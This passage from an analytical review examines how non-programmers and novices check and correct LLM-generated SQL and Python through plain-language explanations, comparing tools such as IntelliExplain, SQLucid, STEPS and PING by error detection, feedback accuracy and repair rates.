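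SQLucid's users rated their confidence in their queries at 6.42 out of 7, although 15% of the queries they completed were wrong. Tian and colleagues use confidence as a stand-in for how accurate people thought they were. There is some basis for using it to compare tools, because average confidence and accuracy both rose from MISP to DIY to SQLucid. But users have to judge one query at a time, and feeling sure about a query is a poor reason to stop reviewing it, because confidence did not distinguish right judgements from wrong ones in Kaufman and Murali's experiment.

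### What makes an error easier to notice

Readers do better when they can compare the explanation with a specific requirement. In the survey by Virk and Liu, the question about prices gave a range of $800 to $1,200, but the explanation mentioned only one price, so readers could find the mismatch by comparing the two. The question about sales peaks didn't list possible causes, so readers had to think of holidays themselves.

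Programmers behaved similarly. Kaufman and Murali asked ten more people to think aloud as they judged assertions. Many compared the assertion with the function's description one condition at a time, and assertions that allowed this tended to be easier to judge. For example, one function had to check, among other things, that all its inputs were whole numbers, and the incorrect assertion left this check out. In the main experiment, 75% of the participants who saw it recognised that it was wrong. The participants who relied on intuition got 7 out of 12 answers wrong.

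Readers can find omissions when the missing item is in a written requirement, but they struggle when they have to supply it from memory. This may be one reason restated questions work for SQL, since the user's own question lists the conditions. It also suggests a precaution that these studies did not test. A marketing manager who included "take holidays into account" in the request could look for holidays in the explanation.

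The location of an error may also matter. Ning and colleagues found that people did better with errors confined to one spot, such as a wrong value in a condition, than with errors that involved several tables. However, the paper's figures are inconsistent, with participants correcting 61% of wrong values in one breakdown and 33% in another. The interviews support the pattern more clearly. Participants also corrected 30% of the hard queries, compared with 73% of the easy ones.

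Explanations are easier to check when readers can see what the program does. Several of Virk and Liu's participants wanted graphs and concrete figures instead of statistical measures, and SQLucid's users looked at intermediate results 3.5 times per task. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) argues that users of an earlier spreadsheet tool, which translated its code back into plain language, could judge the results directly, but that nobody can judge a program spread over many files without reading or running it.

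Visible results can also lead people to neglect the explanation. In *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026), participants using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, judged its programs mainly by their output. This was not always enough, because more than half of them at some point got code that produced no output. Copilot sometimes supplied a plain-language summary of its changes and step-by-step instructions for finding the fault, but participants largely ignored them.

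## How users' feedback becomes a revised program

After noticing an error, a user has to describe it, and the model has to use that description to revise the code. In the IntelliExplain experiments, users gave incorrect feedback much more often than the model failed to apply correct feedback.

### From the user's sentence to new code

IntelliExplain gives the model the user's message, the old program and its explanation, and four worked examples of corrections. The explanation probably helps because the message refers to it. Someone who has never seen the code can write "divide first", and the model can look for that step in the explanation and then for the matching lines of the program.

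The task about factorials shows how differently people can word a correction. The program took the last digit of each factorial first, when it should have divided *b*'s factorial by *a*'s. If *a* is 3 and *b* is 5, the factorials are 6 and 120, so the answer should be the last digit of 20, which is 0. The faulty program returns 6. (If *a* is 2 and *b* is 4, it returns the right answer by luck.)

Yan and colleagues quote three responses to the explanation of this program. One is a short instruction to divide first. Another rewords the original question so loosely that it could be read as asking for the last digit of *a*'s factorial alone. The third gives nearly every step of the program: store the factorial of *a* in a variable called `fact_a`, divide `fact_b` by it, and return the remainder when the quotient is divided by 10.

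Users may have to give correct feedback more than once. In one Python conversation, a participant correctly pointed out an error, but the revised program still contained it. The participant reworded the correction, and the next revision was right. Yan and colleagues suggest that a model may misinterpret feedback that is slightly ambiguous or unlike the text it was trained on. When feedback was unclear, GPT-3.5 often made a wrong assumption instead of asking for clarification. Users therefore have to notice from the next explanation that the error remains, but some participants overlooked small changes between explanations.

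### Which kinds of feedback work

Yan and colleagues sorted the feedback into five types. An instruction says what is wrong or how to fix it. A rephrased question asks for the same thing in other words, and a step-by-step solution tells the model how to write the whole program. Some users of plain GPT-3.5 quoted a failed test case with the output they expected, or pasted the code back and asked the model to debug it.

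For the first three types of feedback, the researchers judged whether the feedback was accurate, meaning that it correctly identified an error or its fix. For these types, "Repaired" in the table is the share of accurate feedback that led to a correct program. For test cases and self-debugging, it is the share of all feedback that did.

| Tool and type of feedback | SQL: frequency | SQL: accurate | SQL: repaired | Python: frequency | Python: accurate | Python: repaired |
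|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelliExplain: instruction | 57% | 62% | 81% | 71% | 75% | 89% |
| IntelliExplain: rephrased question | 39% | 41% | 57% | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| IntelliExplain: step-by-step solution | 3% | 0% | 0% | 27% | 36% | 50% |
| Plain GPT-3.5: instruction | 71% | 43% | 60% | 67% | 43% | 94% |
| Plain GPT-3.5: rephrased question | 9% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 33% | 100% |
| Plain GPT-3.5: test case | 2% | – | 0% | 15% | – | 13% |
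| Plain GPT-3.5: self-debugging | 25% | – | 11% | 21% | – | 30% |

Some of these percentages come from very few conversations. Each 100%, for example, appears to rest on a single success.

Instructions were the most common and most useful type of feedback. With IntelliExplain, accurate instructions led to a correct program in 80.95% of SQL cases and 88.64% of Python cases, which works out to 17 of 21 and 39 of 44. These figures seem to count conversations rather than single messages, so a correction that worked only after rewording would probably count as a success.

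A user cannot know in advance whether an instruction is accurate, so a success rate that includes inaccurate instructions is also useful. When these are included, half of the SQL instructions and about two-thirds of the Python instructions resulted in a correct program. For rephrased SQL questions, the figure was about 24%.

Rephrasing was common in SQL because the explanation was a question. Participants compared it with the original question, saw a difference and tried to word their request more clearly. But a new wording does not necessarily identify which part of the query is wrong. In the task about Spanish-speaking countries, asking again for the "predominant" language would repeat the word that the model had misinterpreted, whereas the objection about official languages pointed to the mistake.

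Step-by-step solutions came mostly from people with some programming experience who felt sure they could solve the problem themselves. Only 8 of about 22 such solutions in Python were accurate, and 4 led to a correct program. A person who writes out the whole method has many more chances to make a mistake than one who objects to a single step. Yan and colleagues also found that the model handled solutions poorly when they were incomplete or had complicated logic.

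Quoting a failed test case rarely helped, since it shows that the output is wrong but not why. IntelliExplain's users stopped quoting failed tests, even though the results were on their screens. Seven of the ten Python participants looked at the results first to decide whether to read the explanation carefully. If a test had failed, they used the explanation mainly to work out what feedback to write. The other three started with the explanation and gave feedback as soon as they found an error.

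IntelliExplain also made the instructions more accurate. In Python, the share of accurate instructions rose from 43% with plain GPT-3.5 to 75%. The repair rate for accurate Python instructions was slightly lower than with plain GPT-3.5, but plain GPT-3.5's rate of 94% was based on only 18 cases, 17 of them repaired, so a different outcome in one or two conversations would close the gap.

### Accurate feedback and complete feedback

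Feedback can be accurate but incomplete if it correctly addresses some of the program's errors but not all of them. In the SQLucid example about flights in the first quarter of 2022, the query had the wrong months and no condition on the year. A user who corrected only the months would still need to add the year.

Of the accurate SQL instructions, 71.43% were complete with IntelliExplain and 60% with plain GPT-3.5. Of the accurate Python instructions, 72.73% were complete with IntelliExplain and 27.78% with plain GPT-3.5. The difference in Python is large, plausibly because a concise description lets a reader see the whole method at once.

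It is less clear how much completeness matters for the repair. Yan and colleagues see a clear relationship between completeness and success, since 82.35% of the successful SQL corrections and 74.36% of the successful Python corrections were complete. But 72.73% of all accurate Python instructions were complete, so the successful ones were complete only slightly more often.

The underlying counts can be worked out from the percentages:

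| Accurate instructions with IntelliExplain | SQL: repaired | Python: repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 14 of 15 | 29 of 32 |
| Incomplete | 3 of 6 | 10 of 12 |

Completeness may well matter for SQL, although six incomplete instructions are too few to be sure. For Python, the effect looks small at most. The results for plain GPT-3.5 support this, since 17 of its 18 accurate Python instructions worked although only 5 were complete. One explanation, from Yan and colleagues, is that when a program needed a complete rewrite, the model sometimes got right the parts the instruction had left out. This probably happens less often when an SQL query is wrong because of a misunderstood request, since the model cannot discover the misunderstanding by itself.

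The four complete instructions that failed are the clearest cases of model error, but they are a small part of what went wrong. There were 94 SQL conversations, not counting tasks that participants skipped because they did not understand the question. Users gave a correction in about 53 of them, the correction was accurate in 28, and 21 ended with a correct query. Of the 85 Python conversations, about 83 included a correction, 53 included an accurate one, and 44 ended with a correct program.

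The most common reason SQL conversations failed was that users accepted or abandoned a faulty query without trying to correct it. In Python, it was that users gave inaccurate corrections. The model failed to act on accurate feedback in only 7 SQL and 9 Python conversations. A newer model would probably follow instructions better than GPT-3.5 did in 2023, but on these figures, even a model that always acted correctly on accurate feedback would have fixed only those 16 conversations, unless it could also recognise when a user's correction was wrong.

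### When users know that the code is wrong

When a user's correction is inaccurate, the user may have misjudged the program, or judged it correctly but worded the correction badly. Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024) removed part of this uncertainty in *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* by testing the code for the user. Feldman and Anderson compared their non-programmers with the beginners in this study.

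The participants were 120 students at three US institutions who had completed one programming course. Each worked on 8 of 48 problems taken from or modelled on such courses. The procedure was much the same. Students described each function to Codex from sample inputs and outputs, saw any failed tests, and could edit the description and try again. The researchers had checked beforehand that Codex could solve every problem given a suitable description.

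On average, only 24% of a student's attempts produced a working program, and students eventually solved 57% of their problems. Some students kept trying for a long time, with one succeeding on the 32nd attempt and another giving up after 26.

The most common edit was adding detail, which 48 of the 120 students mentioned. When students solved a problem after more than one attempt, their final description was about nine words longer than their first. A few students removed detail or changed the order of their sentences. Nguyen and colleagues think that students sometimes kept adding to a description when starting again would have been better.

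Codex's output often misled students about their edits. At some point, 72 of the students changed their description and got the same wrong program back. This happened in 70 of the 340 problems that students abandoned. Codex also chooses its output partly at random, so an unchanged description could produce a different program. One student asked, "if I'm not changing anything, why is that changing?" Students resubmitted an unchanged description 107 times and got a different function 86 times. Eight of these resubmissions succeeded.

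Learning from trial and error is hard under these conditions, because a good edit can fail and resubmitting the same description can succeed. Students did not noticeably improve during the session. Each problem came first for five students and last for another five, and the two groups had similar success rates. Many students also had a wrong idea of how Codex worked. In interviews, 46 described it as looking for keywords, and 13 thought it went through their description line by line. A student who believes it works line by line may polish individual sentences when the description as a whole is unclear.

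The study does not completely isolate the effect of wording. Students knew that the program had failed but had to work out why, and about 10% said they had trouble understanding a problem. But the study does show that detecting an error is not enough to correct it. These students had automatic, nearly perfect error detection and could read some Python, yet they left more than two-fifths of their problems unsolved.

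The review loop might be easier for two reasons. Codex received only the function's name and the latest description, so it wrote a new program each time. IntelliExplain's model starts from the old program and can change one part of it. IntelliExplain also gives its users an explanation to check, while these students had to read the code. However, the students had taken a programming course, which gave them vocabulary that many non-experts lack. Those who had also programmed outside the course wrote more successful descriptions than the others.

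### Editing the explanation itself

In STEPS and SQLucid, the user can edit the explanation instead of writing a message about it. The system uses the position of the edit to identify which part of the query is wrong, and the new text to determine what that part should do.

STEPS handles small edits with fixed rules. If the user replaces a column name, table name or value, the system makes the same replacement in the query. It can also add or remove a column in the output. For more complicated edits, a language model trained on 83,000 pairs of sentences and query parts writes a new version of the edited part. In tests, this model reproduced the correct part 90.6% of the time. STEPS then puts the parts back together and resolves conflicts between them, for example by joining a table that the new part needs.

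Tian and colleagues first tested STEPS with a simulated user who never missed an error. A script compared the generated query with the correct one, explained each part that should have been different, and put a paraphrase of this explanation in the right place. The share of correct queries rose from 57.6% to 97.9%. Under the same kind of test, MISP's yes-or-no questions raised it to 64.4% and DIY's drop-down menus to 64.7%. (NL-EDIT, which accepts free-form feedback, had reached 66.6% according to its own paper.)

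Most of this gain depended on the language model. A stronger query generator was right 74.5% of the time. The fixed rules alone raised that to 78.8%, while the full system raised it to 98.1%. Faulty queries therefore usually needed more than a new name or value.

The simulation shows what is possible when the user finds every error and describes each fix almost perfectly, but real people did less well. In ten minutes, the 24 participants completed an average of 6.7 of 8 tasks with STEPS and got 5.7 right, compared with 3.5 right with DIY and 1.7 with MISP. Mistakes in finding and describing errors probably explain much of the gap between the simulation and the participants' results, though the tasks also differed.

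Some edits fail even though a person would understand them. One sentence in the simulation was a request for all categories whose total therapy cost exceeded 1,000. The model wrote a condition on individual records (`WHERE`) instead of on the totals (`HAVING`). In the study with real users, people sometimes named a column that existed in several tables without saying which table they meant.

SQLucid's users had similar success, needing an average of 1.8 edits to fix the first query when it was wrong. They skipped 4% of tasks, compared with 10% for DIY and 19% for MISP. To estimate the best a user could do, SQLucid's first author attempted 100 tasks and solved 89. In one failure, he asked for people whose citizenship was "French", but the database stored "France". Three participants in the main study suggested that the system propose wordings during editing, which might prevent such mismatches.

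This method needs an explanation in which each sentence corresponds to a part of the code. IntelliExplain's restated question isn't matched to the code this way, so if a user adds "including left-handed opponents", the model still has to identify which condition to remove. A short explanation is easier to compare with the request, but it gives the model less help in finding what to correct.

Di and Zhang (2025), in *Enhancing Code Generation via Bidirectional Comment-Level Mutual Grounding*, apply the same idea to Python with PING, a tool for developers that puts a plain-English comment above almost every statement. In their example, a program should add up the binary digits of a number but adds up its decimal digits instead. For 150, which is 10010110 in binary, the sum should be 4, but the program gets 6. One comment says that the number is converted to a string. The developer changes this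 to say that it is converted to binary, and PING regenerates the code from that point on.

Two experienced programmers used PING to correct hundreds of faulty programs written by several models. One round of edits raised Codex's score on 164 Python tasks from 46.3% to 63.4%, a second raised it to 67.7%, and a third to 70.1%. Three rounds raised DeepSeek Coder's score from 74.4% to 83.5%.

These gains are substantial, but more than half of the programs that were wrong at the start were still wrong after three rounds. The two programmers could read the code and agreed closely on which lines were faulty, so missed errors are probably not the reason. The model that revised the code was small by current standards, and a newer one might do better. Some programs may also have needed a different overall method, which is hard to convey by changing one comment.

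In a study with 10 professional developers and 2 graduate students, 10 of the 12 solved their task with PING and 8 with GitHub Copilot. A difference of two people could easily be due to chance. The comments would be risky for non-experts. In a sample of 385 comments, 16% contained wrong information and another 12% left something out. A developer can check a doubtful comment against the line below it, but someone who cannot read Python might correct the comment without knowing that the code was already right.

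### Repair without a user

A model can also try to repair its own code by rereading it or by running it and checking the results. This saves the user effort and avoids inaccurate user feedback, but the model has to find the error itself.

Plain GPT-3.5 produced a correct program in only 11% of the SQL conversations and 30% of the Python conversations in which participants pasted its code back. These figures can't be fairly compared with the 60% and 94% for accurate instructions, which exclude everyone who gave a wrong instruction. With wrong instructions included, at least 26% of SQL instructions and 40% of Python instructions led to a correct program. Even poorly supported users seem to have done somewhat better than the model alone, though the numbers are small.

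Di and Zhang compared one round of human edits in PING with several automatic methods, all using GPT-3.5. Self-Debugging has the model explain its code and revise it, and Self-Edit runs the code and uses the results to revise it. Both could revise up to three times.

| Method | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Debugging | 61.6% | 59.9% |
| Self-Edit | 62.2% | 56.3% |
| PING, one round of human edits | 65.9% | 71.1% |

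HumanEval and MBPP are collections of short Python tasks, and IntelliExplain's Python questions also come from MBPP. The human edits helped more on MBPP, possibly because its short descriptions leave out more of what the user intends. However, methods that use no human feedback and instead improve how the model plans its answer did almost as well as PING. The best of them came within 0.7 percentage points of PING on each collection, or about one task.

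These comparisons probably understate what a user can contribute, because both collections use fixed task descriptions and judge correctness with tests. When a program crashes or fails a known test, the model can use that failure to revise the program without a user. But if the model reread or ran its query for official languages, it would find no reason to change it.

### Revisions that break working code

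A revision can fix the error the user reported but break another part of the program. Tian and colleagues, drawing on the experiment by Ning and colleagues, report that tools often introduce new errors when they regenerate a whole query to fix one part. This frustrated users and made the original errors harder to fix.

IntelliExplain's model also returns a whole program. Suppose the shop owner from the discount example asks for the 10% discount to apply to orders of exactly 100 dollars too. The model might change `>` to `>=` but also start rounding prices to whole dollars. If the new description includes the corrected discount but not the rounding, the owner will have no reason to look further. In Python, test cases could reveal the rounding, but only if one covers an order whose price should include cents. In SQL, a user would have to spot the change in the results or the restated question.

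PING keeps everything before the edited comment, but it may rewrite correct code that comes later. STEPS regenerates only the parts that the user edited, but the joins it adds automatically can still have side effects. Suppose a query counts the pupils at a school, and the user adds a condition that they must belong to a club. If the system joins the table of club memberships to the table of pupils, a pupil who belongs to two clubs appears in two rows, and the query may count that pupil twice. The explanation would include the join as a step, but a user who does not know how joins work could easily accept it. In SQLucid, the same user could click on that step and see the pupil's name listed twice.

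## How much the loop raises users' success

IntelliExplain's users corrected about twice as many faulty programs as people who used plain GPT-3.5, but they still left nearly four out of five SQL queries wrong.

Yan and colleagues gave IntelliExplain to ten students and plain GPT-3.5 to another ten. Both systems used the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. Each group faced ten SQL questions and ten Python tasks, with five minutes for each. GPT-3.5's first program was wrong on all 20, so the success rate measures how often users corrected a wrong program.

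| Task | Success with plain GPT-3.5 | Success with IntelliExplain | Gain | Reduction in time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | 10.33% | 21.86% | 11.53 points | 39.0% |
| Python | 26.44% | 51.75% | 25.31 points | 15.6% |

(The paper's text once gives the Python gain as 29.89 points, but the success rates in its table differ by 25.31.)

For someone with ten tasks of each kind, this means about one more correct query and two or three more correct Python programs. SQLucid's users fixed roughly seven in ten faulty queries, but half of those users already knew SQL.

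The difference looks larger when time is taken into account. If both groups got through the same number of questions, IntelliExplain's users produced about 3.5 times as many correct queries and 2.3 times as many correct Python programs per minute. But time is an awkward measure because a user who approves a wrong query after 30 seconds also saves time, and the plain group spent part of its time asking what technical terms meant.

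### How certain the gains are

With ten people per system, a few unusually good or bad participants could produce a sizeable gap, so Yan and colleagues used t-tests. A t-test divides the difference between two averages by a measure of how much that difference would vary by chance. The result is used to calculate a p value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two systems were equally good. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

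The p values on Yan and colleagues' project page match a one-sided test with nine degrees of freedom. A one-sided test counts only chance differences in the expected direction, here in favour of IntelliExplain. A two-sided test also counts chance differences against it, which doubles the p value. The last two columns below are calculated from the reported t values and do not appear in the paper.

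| Comparison | t | Reported p | Two-sided p, 9 degrees of freedom | Two-sided p, 18 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL success | 1.935 | 0.043 | 0.085 | 0.069 |
| Python success | 2.361 | 0.021 | 0.043 | 0.030 |
| SQL time | −2.611 | 0.014 | 0.028 | 0.018 |
| Python time | −1.374 | 0.101 | 0.203 | 0.186 |

Two separate groups of ten people would normally give 18 degrees of freedom. Nine degrees of freedom could come from averaging each system's results for each question and comparing the ten pairs of averages. That would test whether the gain holds across questions rather than across people.

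In a two-sided test, the gain in SQL success is no longer significant under either assumption, but the Python gain and the SQL time saving remain significant under both. A one-sided test is defensible if the researchers decided in advance that a negative effect would not interest them, but such an effect was possible because explanations can mislead users.

The same figures give rough 95% confidence intervals, with nine degrees of freedom, of about 2 points worse to 25 points better for SQL and 1 to 50 points better for Python. IntelliExplain probably helped in both languages, but the study could not measure precisely by how much. The SQL result is based on 21 corrected queries in one group and about ten in the other.

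### What else differed between the groups

The two groups differed in more than the explanations they read. Only IntelliExplain's users saw what their code returned, and its Python users also saw when a test failed, so they could learn that a program was wrong without reading an explanation.

IntelliExplain's prompt for revising code also included worked examples, while the plain group just chatted with the model. The study therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from the restated questions and concise descriptions.

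The interviews offer some evidence that the explanations contributed to the gain, since most of the Python participants said they relied on them to word their feedback after a test failed. However, these self-reports don't measure how much of the gain came from the explanations.

An experiment with four groups could measure this. One group would see only the execution results, one only the explanations, one both, and one neither. If people who saw only the results did nearly as well as those who saw both, designers could spend less effort on wording the explanations.

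The study also had no condition without a user, such as the automatic loop in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), which keeps returning failed tests to the model. Yan and colleagues could have run such a loop on the same ten Python tasks and attributed any additional success in their study to the user.

Some of both groups' success may also be luck, because a model sometimes returns a correct program after feedback that adds nothing. Codex did something similar when beginners in Nguyen and colleagues' study resubmitted an unchanged description. Researchers could measure how often this happens by including a group that only pressed "try again".

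### Where the gain came from

Because every first program was wrong, a conversation normally had to pass three stages to succeed. The user had to give feedback, the feedback had to be accurate, and the model had to turn it into a correct program. The success rate is therefore roughly a product:

success rate ≈ share of conversations with feedback × share of that feedback that was accurate × share of accurate instructions that led to a correct program

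The estimates below are calculated by multiplying figures from the study. The plain group's shares of accurate feedback are also calculated, by combining its rates for the different types of feedback.

| Task and system | Gave feedback | Accurate | Repaired | Product | Observed success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL, plain GPT-3.5 | 42% | 31% | 60% | 8% | 10% |
| SQL, IntelliExplain | 57% | 53% | 81% | 24% | 22% |
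| Python, plain GPT-3.5 | 75% | 30% | 94% | 21% | 26% |
| Python, IntelliExplain | 97% | 64% | 89% | 55% | 52% |

The products for IntelliExplain are slightly too high because they use the repair rate for instructions, the type of feedback that worked best. Using the repair rate for all accurate feedback, which is 75% for SQL and 83% for Python, lowers the products to 22% and 51%. The close agreement is expected because all the numbers come from the same conversations.

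The products for the plain group are too low because some members succeeded without saying what was wrong, either by pasting the code back for the model to debug or by quoting a failed test. Adding these cases raises the estimates to about 9% for SQL and 27% for Python.

To see which stage matters most, one can start with the plain group's figures and replace one of them at a time with IntelliExplain's.

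| Figure replaced | SQL | Python |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 21% |
| Share of conversations with feedback | 10% | 27% |
| Share of feedback that was accurate | 13% | 45% |
| Repair rate | 10% | 20% |
| All three | 24% | 55% |

More accurate feedback makes the largest difference in both languages. In Python, it accounts for most of the gain, though IntelliExplain's slightly lower repair rate offsets a little of it. In SQL, all three stages improve, and their effects multiply.

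The calculation somewhat exaggerates the role of accuracy because it counts all pasted code and failed tests as inaccurate feedback, and these were fairly common in the plain group. But the accuracy of instructions alone also rose in both languages, so the pattern doesn't depend on how one counts them.

The calculation can also roughly discount the help Python users got from the tests. Failed tests could explain why 97% of IntelliExplain's conversations included feedback, compared with 75% in the plain group. Without that increase, and with IntelliExplain's other two figures unchanged, the estimated success rate is still 42%, twice the plain group's 21%. This suggests that something besides the warning of a failed test helped users. The explanation is the obvious candidate, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because the test results could also have made feedback more accurate by showing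 users how the output was wrong, such as 40 instead of 50.

The same method shows that IntelliExplain's users did much worse in SQL than in Python mostly because they gave feedback in fewer conversations. If SQL users had given feedback as often as Python users, their estimated success rate would have risen from 24% to 41%. Matching the Python users' accuracy would have raised it only to 29%, and matching their repair rate only to 27%.

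If a better model carried out every accurate correction and nothing else changed, success would reach 30% in SQL and 62% in Python. Perfectly accurate feedback would raise the figures to 46% and 86%. If every user gave feedback, they would be 43% and 57%.

These estimates assume that changing one stage doesn't affect the others, which is doubtful. The users who said nothing may have had the errors that were hardest to see. About half of the first SQL explanations didn't show the error, so pressing those users for feedback could have produced many guesses. The 43% estimate is therefore probably too high. But a better model could improve all three stages if it also wrote clearer explanations.

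### The GPT-4 pilot

Yan and colleagues also tried IntelliExplain with GPT-4, a stronger model, but with only one participant. They report that the explanations and the loop still worked and that success rates were similar to those with GPT-3.5.

One person's results on ten tasks can't show whether a stronger model helps. Someone with an even chance of solving each task could easily solve as few as two or as many as eight, so a real improvement or decline could look like no change. The pilot also didn't compare GPT-4 in IntelliExplain with plain GPT-4, so it didn't test whether the loop keeps its advantage with a better model.

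The pilot is more informative about the explanations. Besides describing the code, GPT-4 added a sentence on how to solve the problem in general, which Yan and colleagues found made its explanations easier to understand. This may well help a novice who doesn't know what the method should look like. But a general sentence about the problem is true whether or not the program follows it, so a user could mistake a correct account of the task for an account of the code.

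### Evidence from newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the IntelliExplain comparison with a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest trial used math word problems instead of code. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) tested whether a clearer format helps people judge and correct solutions from Llama 3.3 70B, a model released in late 2024.

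The loop was similar to IntelliExplain's. Participants read a solution and decided whether it was right. If they thought it was wrong, they wrote feedback on the step where they saw the error, and the model revised the solution from that step. One group read ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The other saw separate steps, each with a goal, assumptions and result, and could click on a step to highlight the earlier ones it depended on.

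Each of the 80 participants judged two correct solutions and two incorrect ones. The results on how they felt did not match the results on how they performed.

| Measure | Ordinary reasoning | Structured steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use, out of 7 | 5.69 | 6.09 |
| Usefulness, out of 7 | 5.43 | 5.83 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 68% | 62% |
| Wrong solutions repaired, among people who recognised at least one | 60% | 36% |

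Both improvements in the ratings were significant in one-sided tests. Neither difference in performance was significant, so the structured format may have done no harm, but there is no sign that it helped people perform better. Only 13 of the 37 people who used it ever recognised a wrong solution, compared with 24 of the 43 who read ordinary reasoning.

The structured solutions were about three times as long, and Schröppel suggests that the extra reading may have cancelled out the benefit of the clearer layout. IntelliExplain made its explanations shorter, so the trial does not contradict Yan and colleagues' results. Still, users liked the structured format, but it did not improve their corrections. The same was true of the rewritten error messages in *Beyond the Traceback*. The task should also have been easier than code review, since anyone with school mathematics can work out the answer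 and compare.

The closest recent trial for databases involved people who could already read SQL. In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) had ten participants use a commercial tool that turned questions into queries with GPT-4o, and had another ten write the queries by hand. Everyone worked on the same 12 BIRD questions, with hints about which columns and operations to use.

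The tool cut the time per query by 31%, but its users answered 46% of the questions correctly, compared with 64% for those who wrote their own SQL. This 18-point difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and it shrinks to 14 points when one session in which the tool kept timing out is excluded. Because the tool's users were faster, both groups produced a similar number of correct answers per hour, 4.6 with the tool and 4.2 without.

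Participants checked the SQL itself, so this study did not test explanations. It still matters for IntelliExplain's time savings because it shows that people can get faster without getting more accurate. Most of the wrong answers came from queries that ran normally and returned a plausible table. Ipeirotis and Zheng leave open how people without SQL training would check such queries.

Research on vibe coding has not filled the gap. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a literature review, compared audiences using 144 sources, 78% of which addressed novices or non-programmers. But the sources did not compare novices with experts, so the review could not report how the two groups' results differ. *Vibe coding* (2025) analysed videos of people programming through conversation with AI and concluded that expertise was essential, but none of the videos showed a non-programmer.

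*Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026) comes closer to the conditions of the review loop. Participants tried a sample application and then had to recreate it by instructing a model, on a platform that hid all the code. The study examined which people did well. It can't show whether explanations help, because it had no comparison group with different explanations or none.

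### What the results mean for current systems

IntelliExplain's success rates cannot be assumed to apply to current models, partly because of the tasks used. Yan and colleagues chose short programs that GPT-3.5 got wrong, and a current model would probably get many of them right on the first try. The remaining errors would come from harder or vaguer requests, and users might find them either easier or harder to spot.

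Newer systems also build whole applications, which can go wrong in ways that a single query can't. In *FlowCheck*, Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and the commercial service Lovable each build four web applications in four stages. They found 23 distinct failures, with at least one from every system. In all three image galleries, clicking a thumbnail opened the wrong picture, which a user would notice at once without needing an explanation.

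Other failures were harder to see. One application scheduled speakers for a workshop, with a rule that each speaker could have only one slot. When a later request allowed several speakers per slot, all three systems dropped the earlier rule, but the application still seemed to work. An explanation could describe the latest change perfectly without mentioning the lost rule, so a user would have to remember the rule and check it again. IntelliExplain's tasks did not test this, because each conversation was about one short program with one fixed purpose.

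Vir and colleagues describe today's vibe coders as judging their progress mainly by using the application, which the plain group could not do. A fair comparison would give both groups a running program and vary only the explanation. IntelliExplain's advantage could be much smaller in such a test.

Finally, the study doesn't measure how review affects programs that are already right, because every first program was wrong. This gap matters more as models improve. Ipeirotis and Zheng put the accuracy of GPT-4-based methods at about 85% on Spider, the source of IntelliExplain's SQL questions, so about 15 of every 100 queries would be wrong. IntelliExplain's users would fix about three of those, and plain GPT-3.5's users one or two, at the success rates Yan and colleagues measured. If IntelliExplain's users also mistook correct queries for wrong ones and broke more than about 4% of the 85, they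 would end up with fewer correct queries than if they had accepted every query unread.

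## Why users accept faulty code too early

The review loop ends when the user finds no more errors, so two people who read the same explanation of the same faulty program can get different results. For example, the restatement of the query about left-handed tennis winners includes an extra condition on the opponents. A user who notices the condition and objects to it gets a revision, while one who misses it and presses "Complete" is left with the faulty query.

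### How often users stopped without objecting

Every first program in the IntelliExplain experiment was wrong, so users who sent no correction always ended with a wrong program. Yan and colleagues found that users gave no corrective feedback in about 43% of the SQL conversations (roughly 41 of 94) and about 3% of the Python ones.

The 43% is an upper limit on immediate premature acceptance, because some of these users may have given up and pressed "Skip" instead of approving the query. Users probably rarely ran out of time, since SQL conversations averaged 90 seconds, well under the five-minute limit.

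Users can also accept a faulty program after correcting one error and missing another. About 32 other SQL conversations included a correction but still ended with a wrong query. Some of those users probably approved the query and others gave up, so premature acceptance could have ended as many as 78% of the SQL conversations. To measure this directly, researchers would have to count how often users press "Complete" on a wrong program, separately from skips and timeouts.

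The first version of the paper, from May 2024, gives different rates. It reports at least one turn of interaction in 53% of SQL cases and 83% of Python cases, and none in the other 47% and 17%. A change of definition does not easily explain the difference, because corrective feedback is one kind of interaction and should be less common than interaction overall. The SQL figures in the two versions are close enough that the discrepancy matters little, but the Python figure is uncertain.

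Problems with the questions also explain some of the users' silence in SQL. On two of the ten questions, most participants saw no error in the explanation, which Yan and colleagues attributed to the questions. Some, for example, asked for a sorted list without saying whether it should be ascending or descending, so a user who accepted either order was hardly making a mistake. If most of the ten users said nothing on both questions, these two account for between a quarter and a half of the 41 conversations in which users gave no feedback.

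The test cases may explain the gap between SQL and Python. When a Python program failed, the system displayed the failure and prompted the user to say what was wrong. SQL users instead saw the model's interpretation of their question and a prompt to mark the question as complete if they agreed. One Python user said of an explanation, "I thought the code was correct, but it could not pass all tests". Without the tests, that person would probably have accepted the program.

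However, the two tasks also differed in programming language, type of explanation and the users' schooling, so they are not a controlled comparison. The failed tests are the most likely reason for the gap, but the study cannot show how much of it they caused.

### What a missed error costs over several rounds

A simple model shows why noticing errors matters so much in a loop that stops when the user is satisfied. Let *s* be the probability that a user notices that a faulty program is wrong, and *r* the probability that the next revision is correct. A user who notices nothing accepts the program, and the loop ends in failure. The probability *S* that a faulty program eventually comes out right is then

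S = s·r + s·(1 − r)·S

The first term is the chance of success in the first round. The second is the chance that the user notices the error but gets a revision that is still wrong, multiplied by the chance of success from there, which is *S* again. Solving for *S* gives

S = s·r / (1 − s(1 − r))

Suppose there are 1,000 faulty programs, with *s* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.8. In the first round, users accept 500 and object to the other 500, and the model repairs 400 of those. Of the 100 it failed to repair, users accept 50 and object to 50, and the model repairs 40. After a few more rounds, the model has repaired about 444 of the original programs, or 44%.

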